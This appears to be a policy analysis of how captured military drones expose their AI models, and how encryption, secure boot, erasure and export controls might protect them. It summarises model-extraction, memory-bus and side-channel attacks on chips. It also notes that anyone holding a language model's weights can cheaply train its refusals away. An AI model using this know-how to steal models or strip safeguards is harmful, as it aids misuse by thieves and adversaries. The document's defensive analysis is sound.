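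Many phone apps protect their models weakly or not at all. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of those, 41 per cent left their models unprotected, so anyone could copy them from the app's files. Simple tools could still extract models from 66 per cent of the apps that encrypted them, because an app has to decrypt its model to run it. Some developers had encrypted their files several times, but the model still ended up in memory in readable form. Apps also shared models, with 18 extracted models used in 347 apps, so each extraction exposed about 19 apps on average.

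Later results vary. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool called DeMistify that extracts models from apps and ran 82.73 per cent of them. *THEMIS* (2025) reports a small trial in which an earlier extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Encryption evidently makes extraction harder, even on a phone that the attacker controls completely. But these figures come from general-purpose tools that researchers ran on many apps. An intelligence service that spent weeks on a single model would probably succeed more often.

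Large companies also ship readable models. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's own software for phones, tablets, computers and televisions. They found readable weights in 368 of them and recognised no encryption in any of the formats. Many models used quantization, which saves space by storing each weight less precisely but does not hide the weights. Apple may not consider these models secret, since most do small jobs such as predicting when a battery will finish charging. The researchers reported a crash and two leaks of internal names to Apple, but not the readable weights. Apple replied that none of the reported problems crossed a security boundary.

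A drone maker that builds on commercial boards and software may leave its models just as exposed by keeping the default settings. DroneXL reported that Russia used an unencrypted Jetson module in at least one Molniya drone. Encrypting the model file requires no retraining and doesn't make the model less accurate, so there is little excuse for not doing it, although it is hard to keep the key from whoever captures the drone.

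### Secure boot and protected chips

A captor who can start the drone's computer with other software can make it decrypt the model and then copy the decrypted model. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. A small program built permanently into the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the drone's own software. If a signature is wrong, the computer does not start.

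Secure boot works only if the first program to run has no flaw, because the maker can't correct that program after manufacture. The approved software must also have no bug that lets a captor take control while it is running. Secure boot also doesn't keep files secret by itself. Apple's devices check a seal on their system files at startup, yet Agyemang and colleagues could still read the models in those files.

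The same researchers tested the effect of changing a model after startup. On a virtual iPhone with the usual restrictions removed, they altered 16 bytes of one model's weights. The model then gave a different answer to seven of eight test inputs and no definite answer to the eighth. They saw no check that would have detected the change, though restarting the device restored the original behaviour. A startup check leaves much less time for such tampering on an attack drone, which starts up minutes before its only flight, than on a phone, which can run for weeks between restarts.

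The key can go into a chip, or a part of the main processor, that uses the key on request but never reveals it. The designer then assumes that the captor can't open the chip or work out the key from how the chip behaves. The chip also has to distinguish the drone's own software from the captor's, or it will decrypt the model for both. A protected key is therefore of little use without secure boot.

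Some processors can also run the model in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for secure computing inside memory chips, describes this as hardware isolation that keeps code and data confidential even if an attacker controls the operating system. However, the paper notes that an attacker with physical access can read or alter data as it moves from the processor to separate memory chips, or recover it from those chips afterwards.

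Phone makers can often ignore physical attacks on memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) uses TrustZone, the protected area in Arm processors, to defend language models on phones against an attacker who controls the phone's ordinary software. It leaves out physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't encrypt the memory. This is sensible if the main threat is a malicious app, but whoever captures a drone will soon open the case and have physical access to the memory.

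Server processors do encrypt their memory, but researchers have defeated that too. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) read the traffic between processor and memory with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The processors encrypted the same data into the same ciphertext each time, which revealed enough for the researchers to recover secret keys. Intel's processors use one of these keys to prove to remote customers that their data is protected. With that key, the researchers ran programs without any protection and still passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing. AMD's newest server processors were also vulnerable.

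Neither manufacturer treated this as a fault to repair. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) mentions two similar earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. An attacker may not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the seed of a root key from an AMD server processor with software alone.

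Attack drones don't carry these processors, so the results don't prove that the protection on a Jetson would fail in the same way. The manufacturers' reasoning is more relevant to weapons, because they design for data centres, where guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure building before they trust it with secrets, and a captured drone could not pass that check.

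Small models are easier to protect because they can fit in the memory inside a processor. A detector with three million weights, stored as one byte each, takes up three megabytes, which some processors can hold on the chip. If the drone decrypts the weights there and never sends them off the chip, a captor can't read them from the wiring or from separate memory chips and has to attack the processor itself.

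### Reading a model from a chip's emissions

A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic field change slightly with the numbers it processes. Side-channel attacks use these changes to infer secrets without reading the memory. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights this way from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, including the Orin Nano that a Swedish startup uses in its attack drones. The measurements took about ten days on the older Jetson Nano but only one on the Orin Nano, and processing them took another day or two.

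After that, recovering each weight took five or six minutes. At five minutes each, recovering all the weights of a detector with three million would take one computer 28 years, or 1,000 computers about ten days, which a state could afford. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but an army can't prevent access to a drone it has lost.

Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture. Another group showed how to find the architecture on a different chip, Google's Edge TPU. According to NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, the method recreated a model with 99.91 per cent accuracy. That figure refers only to the design of each layer, because the method does not recover the weights. *TPUXtract*, the paper behind the announcement, tested the method on well-known networks such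 as ResNet-50. The attacker needs the captured device to be working and also needs a second one with the same specifications, which is easy to buy if the board is an ordinary commercial product.

Side channels can also reveal a model's inputs. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers them from the Edge TPU. That is serious for a device that processes medical images, but much less so for a lost drone, which has usually stopped filming by the time anyone measures it. *Kraken* (2026) showed, only as a proof of concept, that leakage from a language model on a consumer graphics card can be detected at a distance. If such attacks improve, an army would have to worry about the computers it still holds as well as those that have been captured.

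Reading a complete network in this way is much harder than these results suggest. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), who include several of the BarraCUDA researchers, simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. They counted how many measurements this attacker would need to build a copy as accurate as the original, and compared that with the number needed to recover a key for AES, the standard cipher.

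| Target | Layers | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 classifier | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 classifier | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number rises so steeply because a network discards information as it works. Its deeper layers receive less varied inputs, which makes it harder to tell one possible weight from another. Realistic noise made the attack far less effective. With more than 12 million simulated measurements of another trained network, Qaiss and colleagues exactly recovered about a third of the first layer's weights and less than 2 per cent of the second layer's. They conclude that recovering a full model exactly under realistic conditions remains an open challenge.

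An army shouldn't rely too heavily on this. The simulations used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the researchers think models with integer weights may be easier to attack. Small computers often run such models, as the Orin Nano did in Horvath and colleagues' experiment. An enemy can also benefit from part of a model. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the others, they needed less data to match the original's accuracy, and their adversarial examples fooled the original more often.

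The first row of the table also suggests that if a captor finds an encrypted model, the cipher key may be much easier to extract than the weights it protects. Extraction would be harder on real chips, which are noisier than the simulation and, if they are good, disguise their power use. Even so, the component that decrypts the model needs this disguise more than the one that runs it.

### Erasure and self-destruction

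A drone can also destroy its secrets when it crashes or when someone tampers with it. Erasing the whole model file is unreliable, because it takes time and flash memory often keeps old copies of overwritten data. If the file is encrypted, the drone only has to erase the key. The key may be 16 bytes long, and erasing it takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Erasure still requires power and a working trigger. A crash may tear out the battery before the impact sensor reacts, leaving the key in permanent storage. Designers can avoid this by keeping the key only in memory that goes blank without power, although some memory chips hold their contents briefly after losing it. A drone that lands softly with its battery half full would still hold the key. A timer can erase it, say, an hour after launch, but the enemy may reach the drone before then.

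A trigger that is too sensitive will sometimes erase the key during an attack that is going well. If this happens on 2 per cent of flights, and guidance adds 19 hits per 100 sorties, as calculated from Jajcay's figures, false alarms would reduce hits by about four per 1,000 sorties. An army could easily accept that if a pilot can take over, but if the drone has no link, each false alarm wastes the whole drone.

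The key could also stay off the drone for most of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and the same message could carry the key. A drone that crashed or ran out of battery before then would hold only an encrypted file. One that failed later, such as a dud lying beside its target, might still have the key in memory. If all the drones carry the same weights, one dud with the key is enough to expose the model, but the enemy would have far fewer wrecks worth examining. This method wouldn't work for a drone that flies without a link from the start.

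Self-destruction depends on explosives instead of software. The warhead may destroy the computer when it explodes, but in about 10 per cent of Jajcay's sorties the drone hit its target and the warhead did not explode. Those drones are the most likely to leave an intact computer. A small separate charge with its own battery and fuse would be more dependable, but it would add weight and endanger the crew and anyone who found the drone later, including children. A charge that goes off when someone opens the case is in effect a booby trap, which the law of war restricts. Even expensive aircraft don't always destroy themselves, as the RQ-170 that Iran showed on television was almost intact.

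### How much time protection buys

The value of all these measures depends on how many intact computers the enemy captures. Under the earlier assumptions, one lost drone in 100 gives the enemy a working computer, so an army that loses 500 drones a day loses about five working computers a day. If the protection fails on one computer in ten, the enemy has an even chance of reading a model within a day and a half. For the army to have an even chance of keeping its models unread for three weeks, the protection could fail on no more than about one computer in 150.

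A small fleet benefits much more from the same protection. Suppose an army loses 20 reconnaissance aircraft, and each has a one in ten chance of being captured with its computer intact. Without protection, the enemy has an 88 per cent chance of reading at least one model. Protection that works nine times out of ten cuts that to 18 per cent.

These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but the first attack on a chip may take months of expert work and the next only a day. If every drone has the same key, breaking one chip also opens the encrypted files on all the others, and perhaps future updates. Giving each drone its own key avoids this and adds little work, because the factory only has to encrypt the same model again. The captor still learns the weights that the drones share, but has to break another chip to read the next version.

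Protection is therefore best treated as a delay that adds to the exploitation time. If the army replaces models every 28 days and the enemy captures one on day 2, as before, two weeks of protection would lengthen the exploitation time from one week to three and cut the exposed share of the model's service from 68 to 18 per cent. The army should expect the delay to shrink as the enemy gains practice, and should change the hardware, or at least how it stores keys, before the delay disappears.

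Used this way, tamper resistance is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. An army could keep its codebooks in a locked chest without violating his second requirement, provided that the code stayed safe after someone broke the lock. But designers who trust the hardware may be tempted to skip other precautions. If they assume the chip can't be read and so don't test the model against an enemy who has its weights, they are relying on secrecy again.

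### How far phones and laptops resemble weapons

Phones and laptops increasingly run capable AI models, including language models. Their makers face some of the same difficulties as an army with drones. They distribute huge numbers of identical copies of a model to people who can take the device apart at leisure, and they can't recall a file that someone has already copied. Agyemang and colleagues found that 22 model files for the iPad were identical to those for the iPhone, so a weakness in one of those models on one device also exists on the other.

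A researcher who attacks a phone has a working device and a charger, and can buy another phone if that one breaks, while someone who captures a drone may have a scorched board with no battery. Phone studies therefore tend to overstate how easily an enemy could extract the model from any particular drone. But an army at war has more money and a stronger motive than most people who take phone apps apart.

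The closest civilian equivalents of a target detector are filters, which also have to recognise things that someone wants to slip past them. In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, who work for a security company, describe how they extracted the model behind Google's nudity filter from an Android phone and used it to make pictures that the filter misjudged. One of Apple's text-message filters correctly sorted all 20 messages in Agyemang and colleagues' test, but misclassified 13 of them after the researchers inserted invisible characters. The main harm in such cases is that people learn to defeat the filter, and the maker can repair at least part of the damage by sending out a better one, as an army can with a better detector.

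A general language model is different because its main danger is misuse by whoever holds it. Someone who steals a model that can help write malicious software wants it to work well and has no need to fool it. Makers usually train such a model to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behavior, and anyone who has those weights can train the refusals away, generally with far less data and computing than the original training took. A target detector might have a similar safeguard if its makers trained it to ignore their own vehicles, but an enemy who copied the detector would retrain it to attack those vehicles.

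Rotating to a new version also does little to prevent misuse, because thieves can keep using a stolen language model with all its abilities, just as they can a copied detector. The stolen copy becomes less important only as better models become widely available.

### Which civilian remedies carry over

A dangerous general model is safest on a server, where the company can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and withdraw it altogether. An army can run a drone's model this way only while the drone's link holds. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study from the AI policy research institute GovAI, predicts that armies will combine approaches, with the most sophisticated models drawing on computers outside the drone and smaller, less capable ones running on board.

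A company can also split a model, with some layers on the device and the rest on a server, so that a thief gets only part of it. Qaiss and colleagues' experiments suggest that the missing part must be large. The more layers the researchers had, the less data they needed to rebuild the rest and the better their attacks worked on the original. A split would also make the drone depend on its radio link again. Keeping the remaining layers in a protected chip on the drone avoids this problem, but is only as secure as the chip.

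Locking a model to a key is more ambitious. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to work only on pictures that an image-editing program has altered according to a secret text instruction, such as "with oil pastel". They edit 95 per cent of the training pictures this way and keep the correct labels. They leave the other 5 per cent unedited but give them wrong labels, so the model learns to fail on ordinary pictures. To use the model, its owner must edit each new picture with the same program, settings and instruction.

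The lock works well as long as the thief lacks the instruction. Across several image collections, the locked classifiers averaged 5.72 per cent accuracy on unedited pictures and 92.28 per cent on properly edited ones, close to the 93.94 per cent of unlocked models. A detector for street scenes lost more performance, even with the right instruction. Its score for finding objects, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.438 without the lock to 0.388 with the lock and the right instruction, and to 0.005 with the lock on unedited pictures.

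Guessing was a more serious threat than one would expect from the locked scores. An attacker who knew the editing program and tried random instructions reached 62.82 per cent accuracy on average against locks based on painting styles. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 6.46 per cent by adding a secret component to the editing program. When the attacker also saw ten edited pictures and asked an AI model to guess the instruction, accuracy was 68.48 per cent without the secret component and 37.19 per cent with it. The instruction is therefore much weaker than a cipher key, and much of the security comes from hiding part of the program.

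ModelLock suits a company that sends its data to an outside firm for training and fears that the firm will leak the trained model. It is a poor fit for a drone that works without a link, because the drone would have to carry the instruction and the editing program alongside the locked model. The program also makes five passes through a large image-generating network for each picture, or 100 passes a second for a drone that handles 20 frames a second. A captor who had only the weights could try to train a substitute for the editing step, as Rusu and colleagues did to defeat keyed image defences. An army that wants to lock stored models can use ordinary encryption, which is faster and uses a cryptographic key.

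The last option is to accept that the model will get out. Some companies publish the weights of general models. They can't take a model back, so before releasing it they have to decide whether the world would be safe if someone removed its refusals. An army can apply the same test to a detector by asking, before the first flight, what an enemy could do with a retrained copy. If the enemy could do very little, as may be true of a commodity detector, the army can spend its money on replacements instead of on protecting the model. If the copy would be dangerous, the army can leave the dangerous ability out of the version it ships, as a cautious company does.

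This test will become more important if drones start to carry general models small enough to run on board. Such a model might follow spoken orders, plan a route and describe what it sees, and a captor could use it for purposes unrelated to drones. The army would still have to worry about paint and decoys, but it would also face the same problem as a software company, because a copy remains useful to whoever has it and no update can take it back.

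## Supplying AI-enabled weapons to partner militaries

An army that gives AI-enabled drones to an ally can't take most of these precautions by itself. The partner decides where the drones fly and how many losses to accept. It also guards the depots, installs updates when its crews have time, and may or may not notice that a drone is missing. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that American policy allows sales of autonomous weapons, although the United States would lose exclusive control over them once they were abroad.

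If both armies use the same weights, the army that loses more drones largely determines the risk for both. Suppose the supplier loses 20 drones and the partner 1,000, and one lost drone in 1,000 yields a readable model. The chance that someone reads the model is 2 per cent from the supplier's losses alone, but 64 per cent from both armies' losses together. The supplier's enemy could also get the model from another country that captured it. China passed a Taiwanese Sidewinder missile on to the Soviet Union, and a model file is far easier to pass on than a missile.

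A partner that updates late is also exposed when the enemy captures someone else's weapons. Suppose the supplier replaces its model every 21 days, and a partner fighting the same enemy installs each version 30 days after the supplier does. If the enemy reads a version on day 2 and needs 21 days to exploit it, the countermeasure is ready on day 23. The supplier retired that version on day 21, but the partner will install it on day 30 and be exposed for all 21 days it is in use.

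### What American rules protect

The United States publishes many of its rules on exporting sensitive weapons, and they centre on critical program information (CPI). The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines CPI as the parts of a capability that give American forces a technical advantage and whose compromise "undermines U.S. military preeminence". Its examples are software algorithms and hardware, on the weapon itself or on its maintenance and training equipment.

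The protection CPI gets depends partly on its exposure, meaning the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the weapon, and partly on the consequences of losing it, including how long the United States would need to regain its advantage. A one-way attack drone is about as exposed as a weapon can be. The consequences vary more, because engineers might replace a simple detector in two weeks but need years to replace one built from secret footage. The instruction also requires consistent protection for similar CPI in different programmes, including CPI that one programme takes over from another. If a cheap drone carried the detector from an expensive aircraft, officials couldn't give the detector less protection just because the drone was cheap.

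The Department of Defense's directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) covers government sales, commercial sales, transfers of surplus weapons and any other export that contains critical program information (CPI). It defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" exploitation, to impede countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and alteration of the weapon. This definition covers countering and copying but doesn't mention what a captor might infer about the supplier's intelligence sources.

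Neither document mentions AI models, model weights or training data. Officials could easily count weights as software algorithms, especially since the list of examples is open-ended. Training data fits less easily, because it usually stays on a developer's server and the examples cover items on the weapon or its support equipment.

Many onboard models may not qualify as critical program information (CPI). According to DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Pentagon's school for weapons buyers, something may be CPI if it provides a clear technological advantage in war, or if it uses a method unique to American government or industry that has no substitute. A detector trained on public pictures would probably fail both tests. That is reasonable if the concern is copying, since the enemy could train such a detector itself. But the enemy could also use a captured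 detector to develop a countermeasure, and a good one would harm the partner's drones as much as if the detector were a state secret. The definition of CPI covers only harm to American preeminence, so a model that only the partner relies on might get no protection even if its capture could make the partner lose a battle.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), directive 3000.09, deals with AI more directly. It requires appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms and AI that is resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. A modified autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. For exports, however, the directive refers officials to the existing process for releasing technology. The directive's scope is also disputed, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous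 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### From the release decision to the partner's depot

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages American arms sales to other governments. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of its manual, lists 18 groups of questions that American officials may have to answer before a partner formally requests a sensitive weapon. The questions cover whether the partner can account for and safeguard the weapon, whether it trades arms with potential adversaries of the United States, and whether other countries sell something comparable. None of them covers how quickly the partner would install software updates or whether it would report which version a lost weapon carried.

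If the weapon contains critical program information (CPI), officials can't make a formal offer until the Pentagon's anti-tamper office has approved a protection plan in writing. If no plan exists, the programme must submit one at least 60 days before the offer. Testers must finish checking the protection 60 days before export. If the weapon contains no CPI, officials must document that, according to the checklist in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Releasability Policy*.

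A supplier on a 21-day schedule would release nearly three versions in sixty days. If every new set of weights had to go through these steps, the partner would always be flying a model that the supplier had already replaced. It makes more sense to approve the protection once, including the encryption and the drone's key storage, and then let engineers change the weights inside it. Officials would need to review the model again if a new version was trained on more sensitive footage than the last one. The manual contains a loose precedent, since it allows the United States to sell a partner continuing revisions to technical documents the partner has already bought.

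Large drones go through a further check under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles. Its strictest category covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Under the current manual, officials prepare such a sale while a working group reviews it. They assume approval unless they hear otherwise, but the group must still approve the sale before the formal offer. Range and payload are a poor guide to what a captured model would reveal, since a drone that carries five kilograms can hold a detector worth protecting.

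After delivery, the partner has to protect the weapon about as well as the United States would and get American consent before passing it on. According to DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*, American officials check this through routine observations at least once a quarter. For weapons under enhanced monitoring, they also assess the storage sites and count the weapons by serial number every year. The risk of losing CPI is one ground for enhanced monitoring. DSCA keeps the list of weapons under enhanced monitoring on a restricted site, so outsiders can't check whether it includes any AI-enabled drones.

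These checks suit missiles in a bunker much better than drones at the front. In a 2022 memorandum, DSCA acknowledged that it had designed its monitoring for peacetime, when officials can visit storage sites, and added procedures for hostile environments. Even perfect monitoring of depots would miss most captures, because one-way drones are exposed to capture mainly after they leave the depot for use. The manual's examples of entries for a weapon's status are "active", "expended" and "destroyed". A dud that the enemy recovered intact might be listed as expended, just like a drone that blew up a truck.

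A supplier that rotates its models needs a different record, one that lists where each drone was lost, whether its warhead exploded, and which model version and keys it carried. Crews could enter these details on a tablet in a few seconds. The partner may not want to share them, because loss rates are secret and sometimes embarrassing. Weekly totals for each model version would reveal much less, and the supplier could still tell from them which versions the enemy is likely to have.

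Exports of cipher equipment follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely. According to the DSCA manual, certain devices containing cryptographic logic are unclassified as long as no key is loaded, though the United States still controls who gets them. A partner can therefore hold such a device without holding the main secret. The same rule would work for a drone's model only if the model were harmless without its key. No keyed defence tested so far has achieved this.

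### Less capable models and separate weights

Suppliers have long sold weaker versions of their weapons abroad. The Pentagon calls the design work this requires defense exportability features. A Department of Defense budget document for 2018 says that leaving export variants until late in a programme raises costs, delays deliveries and makes sensitive technology more likely to be compromised. Under the U.S. Code's *Technology protection features activities*, the contractor normally pays half the cost of such features. In 2024 Congress removed wording that tied this work to a weapon's research and development phase. An earlier law gives the Pentagon until 22 December 2026 to revise its guidance so that programmes' protection plans also determine whether the weapon can be exported.

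An export variant of a model is just a different file, so it costs far less to produce than an export aircraft with a different radar. The supplier can leave out sensitive targets, such as a new air-defence radar, and footage from sources it wants to conceal. It should do so by training the export model without that material, not just by blocking the user's access to it.

Making the export model less accurate is harder to justify. Suppose the supplier's own model recognises 90 per cent of targets and the export version 80 per cent. A partner that would have needed 10,000 drones with the better model would then need 11,250. *Inside Ukraine's most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price of a Hornet at roughly $5,000, and at that price the extra drones would cost $6.25 million. They would also give the enemy more wrecks to search. If the export version is also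 worse at telling civilian vehicles from military ones, it puts civilians in the partner's war at greater risk to protect the supplier's secrets.

Giving each partner different weights with the same accuracy avoids these problems. A capture then exposes that partner's drones completely, but everyone else's only to the extent that the models share weaknesses. The supplier has to train the models separately to get this benefit. Testing is the main expense. If five partners each receive a new version every 21 days, and each version must pass 300 trials without error, the supplier needs about 26,000 trials a year.

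The partner could also train the model itself. The supplier would deliver the drone, the training software and perhaps a public base network, and the partner would add its own footage. A captured drone would then not expose a secret detector belonging to the supplier, and the partner wouldn't have to reveal its intelligence sources. The partner could also retrain the model within days if the enemy repainted its trucks. This suits a country like Ukraine, which has millions of labelled frames and many engineers. A small army that has never fought the enemy it fears has no such footage, and its first model might be dangerously bad at recognising civilians. It would do better to start with the supplier's model and learn to retrain it.

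### Updates and keys in the supplier's hands

A supplier can also keep some control after delivery. It can sign every update, so that the partner's drones accept only models it has approved. Or it can issue a licence, a small signed file with an expiry date, which the drone checks before launch. If the supplier stops renewing the licence, the drones stop working when it expires.

An expiring licence helps against theft from a depot, because the stolen drones stop working after a while unless the thief can alter their software. It does almost nothing against capture, because someone who has read the weights can run them on another board, where no program checks the date. A supplier worried about capture should therefore focus on encryption and frequent updates rather than rely on a remote switch.

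A partner's serious objection is that a weapon that needs a foreign company's signature may stop working in the middle of a war because of an election, a quarrel or a bankruptcy. This fear has some basis. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week. In February 2026 Russian forces lost most of their access to Starlink when its operator, SpaceX, and Ukraine's defence ministry limited the service to approved terminals. A central switch would also attract enemy hackers, who could disable every partner's drones by breaking into one company.

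Design choices can partly address the objection. If licences last 90 days and the supplier renews them every week, the partner has at least 83 days left when renewals stop. The drone could also keep a simple detector with no expiry date, so that in a dispute the partner would lose the best model but could still use the weapon. If the drone accepts an update only when both the supplier and the partner have signed it, the supplier can't use one to disable the fleet without the partner's approval, but the partner can also delay an urgent correction.

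The partner would still have to trust that the software contains no hidden switch, unless it can inspect the code. Suppliers usually resist inspection, but a supplier that has really designed its weapons on the assumption of capture gives up little by showing a partner code it expects the enemy to read anyway.

Withholding updates can do as much damage as an off switch, only more slowly. If the supplier sends no new models, the partner's drones keep flying with the last one, and the enemy needs only one captured drone with a readable model and a few weeks to develop a countermeasure. Extending the licence wouldn't help with that. The partner needs its own people, footage and computers to retrain the model, and its contract should give it the right to do so from the start. The supplier would then no longer be able to decide what the drones attack. For a commodity detector, that seems an acceptable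 loss of control if it lets an ally keep fighting. For a model built from secret data, the supplier may reasonably refuse, and the partner should then avoid depending on that model for its defence.

### What the Hornet's maker risked and gained

The Hornet drone is the best public test of these arguments. According to The Insider, its maker, Perennial Autonomy, was formerly called Swift Beat and was founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Udinmwen reports that the drone can carry five kilograms of explosives up to 200 kilometres on a one-way flight. Russian forces will inevitably capture drones like this, and they have already captured many.

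The detector was probably not the maker's greatest secret. Ukrainian companies build detectors for the same vehicles from public pictures, so it might well not qualify as CPI. Neither the company nor the American government appears to have said publicly whether any part of the Hornet does. If the Russian claims to have run the Hornet's software are true, doing so took more than six months, but outsiders can't tell whether good protection caused the delay or nobody had tried very hard before.

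The greater risk to the Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, was to its other products. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Achieves World First as AI-Powered Drone Takes Down Russia’s Jet-Powered Geran-5* reports that a new drone from the company made the first AI-guided interception of a Geran-5. The US Army has tested another of the company's interceptors, the Bumblebee V2. A detector for aircraft probably has different weights from one for trucks, but the drones may share tracking software or store their keys in the same way. If so, a Hornet lost in Ukraine could reveal something about a weapon that American soldiers may one day use. Nobody outside the company knows how much the products share. The Pentagon's rules on inherited CPI are meant to settle such questions.

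In return, the maker learned how its drones perform in a real war, against jamming, mud and an enemy who changes his camouflage, which no test range offers. Its technicians had already used mission data to improve the first Bumblebee within months. But the data has gaps, because a drone that flies without a link can't send back the last minutes of its attack, which are the most informative. Unless another drone films the strike, any recording stays in the wreck, where the Russians may find it first.

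This exchange was probably good for the company. It gave up drones that cost $5,000 each and a model it would have had to replace anyway, and gained much of what it needed to build the replacement. The exchange is less clearly good for the American government, because the government would suffer from any weakness the Hornet shares with the US Army's drones but may not have a right to the company's combat data.

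### Battlefield data as payment

Ukraine now offers this kind of exchange as a matter of policy. The Insider reports that after meeting Palantir's head, Alex Karp, in May 2026, the then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said partners could train their AI on real data from a modern war, while Ukraine would get autonomous systems faster. The opening of Avengers Labs to British companies and the American plan Hale described to train drone models on Ukrainian footage show how much demand there is.

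This makes Ukraine a supplier too, with concerns much like those of the United States. American officials count weapons by serial number and inspect the buildings that hold them, while Ukraine keeps its military footage inside a protected training environment. Model weights can escape both kinds of control, because they leave the protected environment when training ends and may later be installed on a drone that no Ukrainian official has counted.

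Suppose a foreign company trains a detector on Ukrainian footage and sells it to a third army, which then loses a drone carrying it to a country friendly to Russia. That country could test the detector on Russian vehicles, find disguises that work and share them with Russia. Ukraine's own drones might then start missing trucks because of a capture on another continent. Ukraine could reduce this risk by requiring companies that want its data to promise not to sell the weights to others without its consent, and to report the loss of any drone that carries them. It has leverage because few other countries can offer comparable footage. But a report helps only if Ukraine's own models are different enough from the lost one, or if it has replacements ready.
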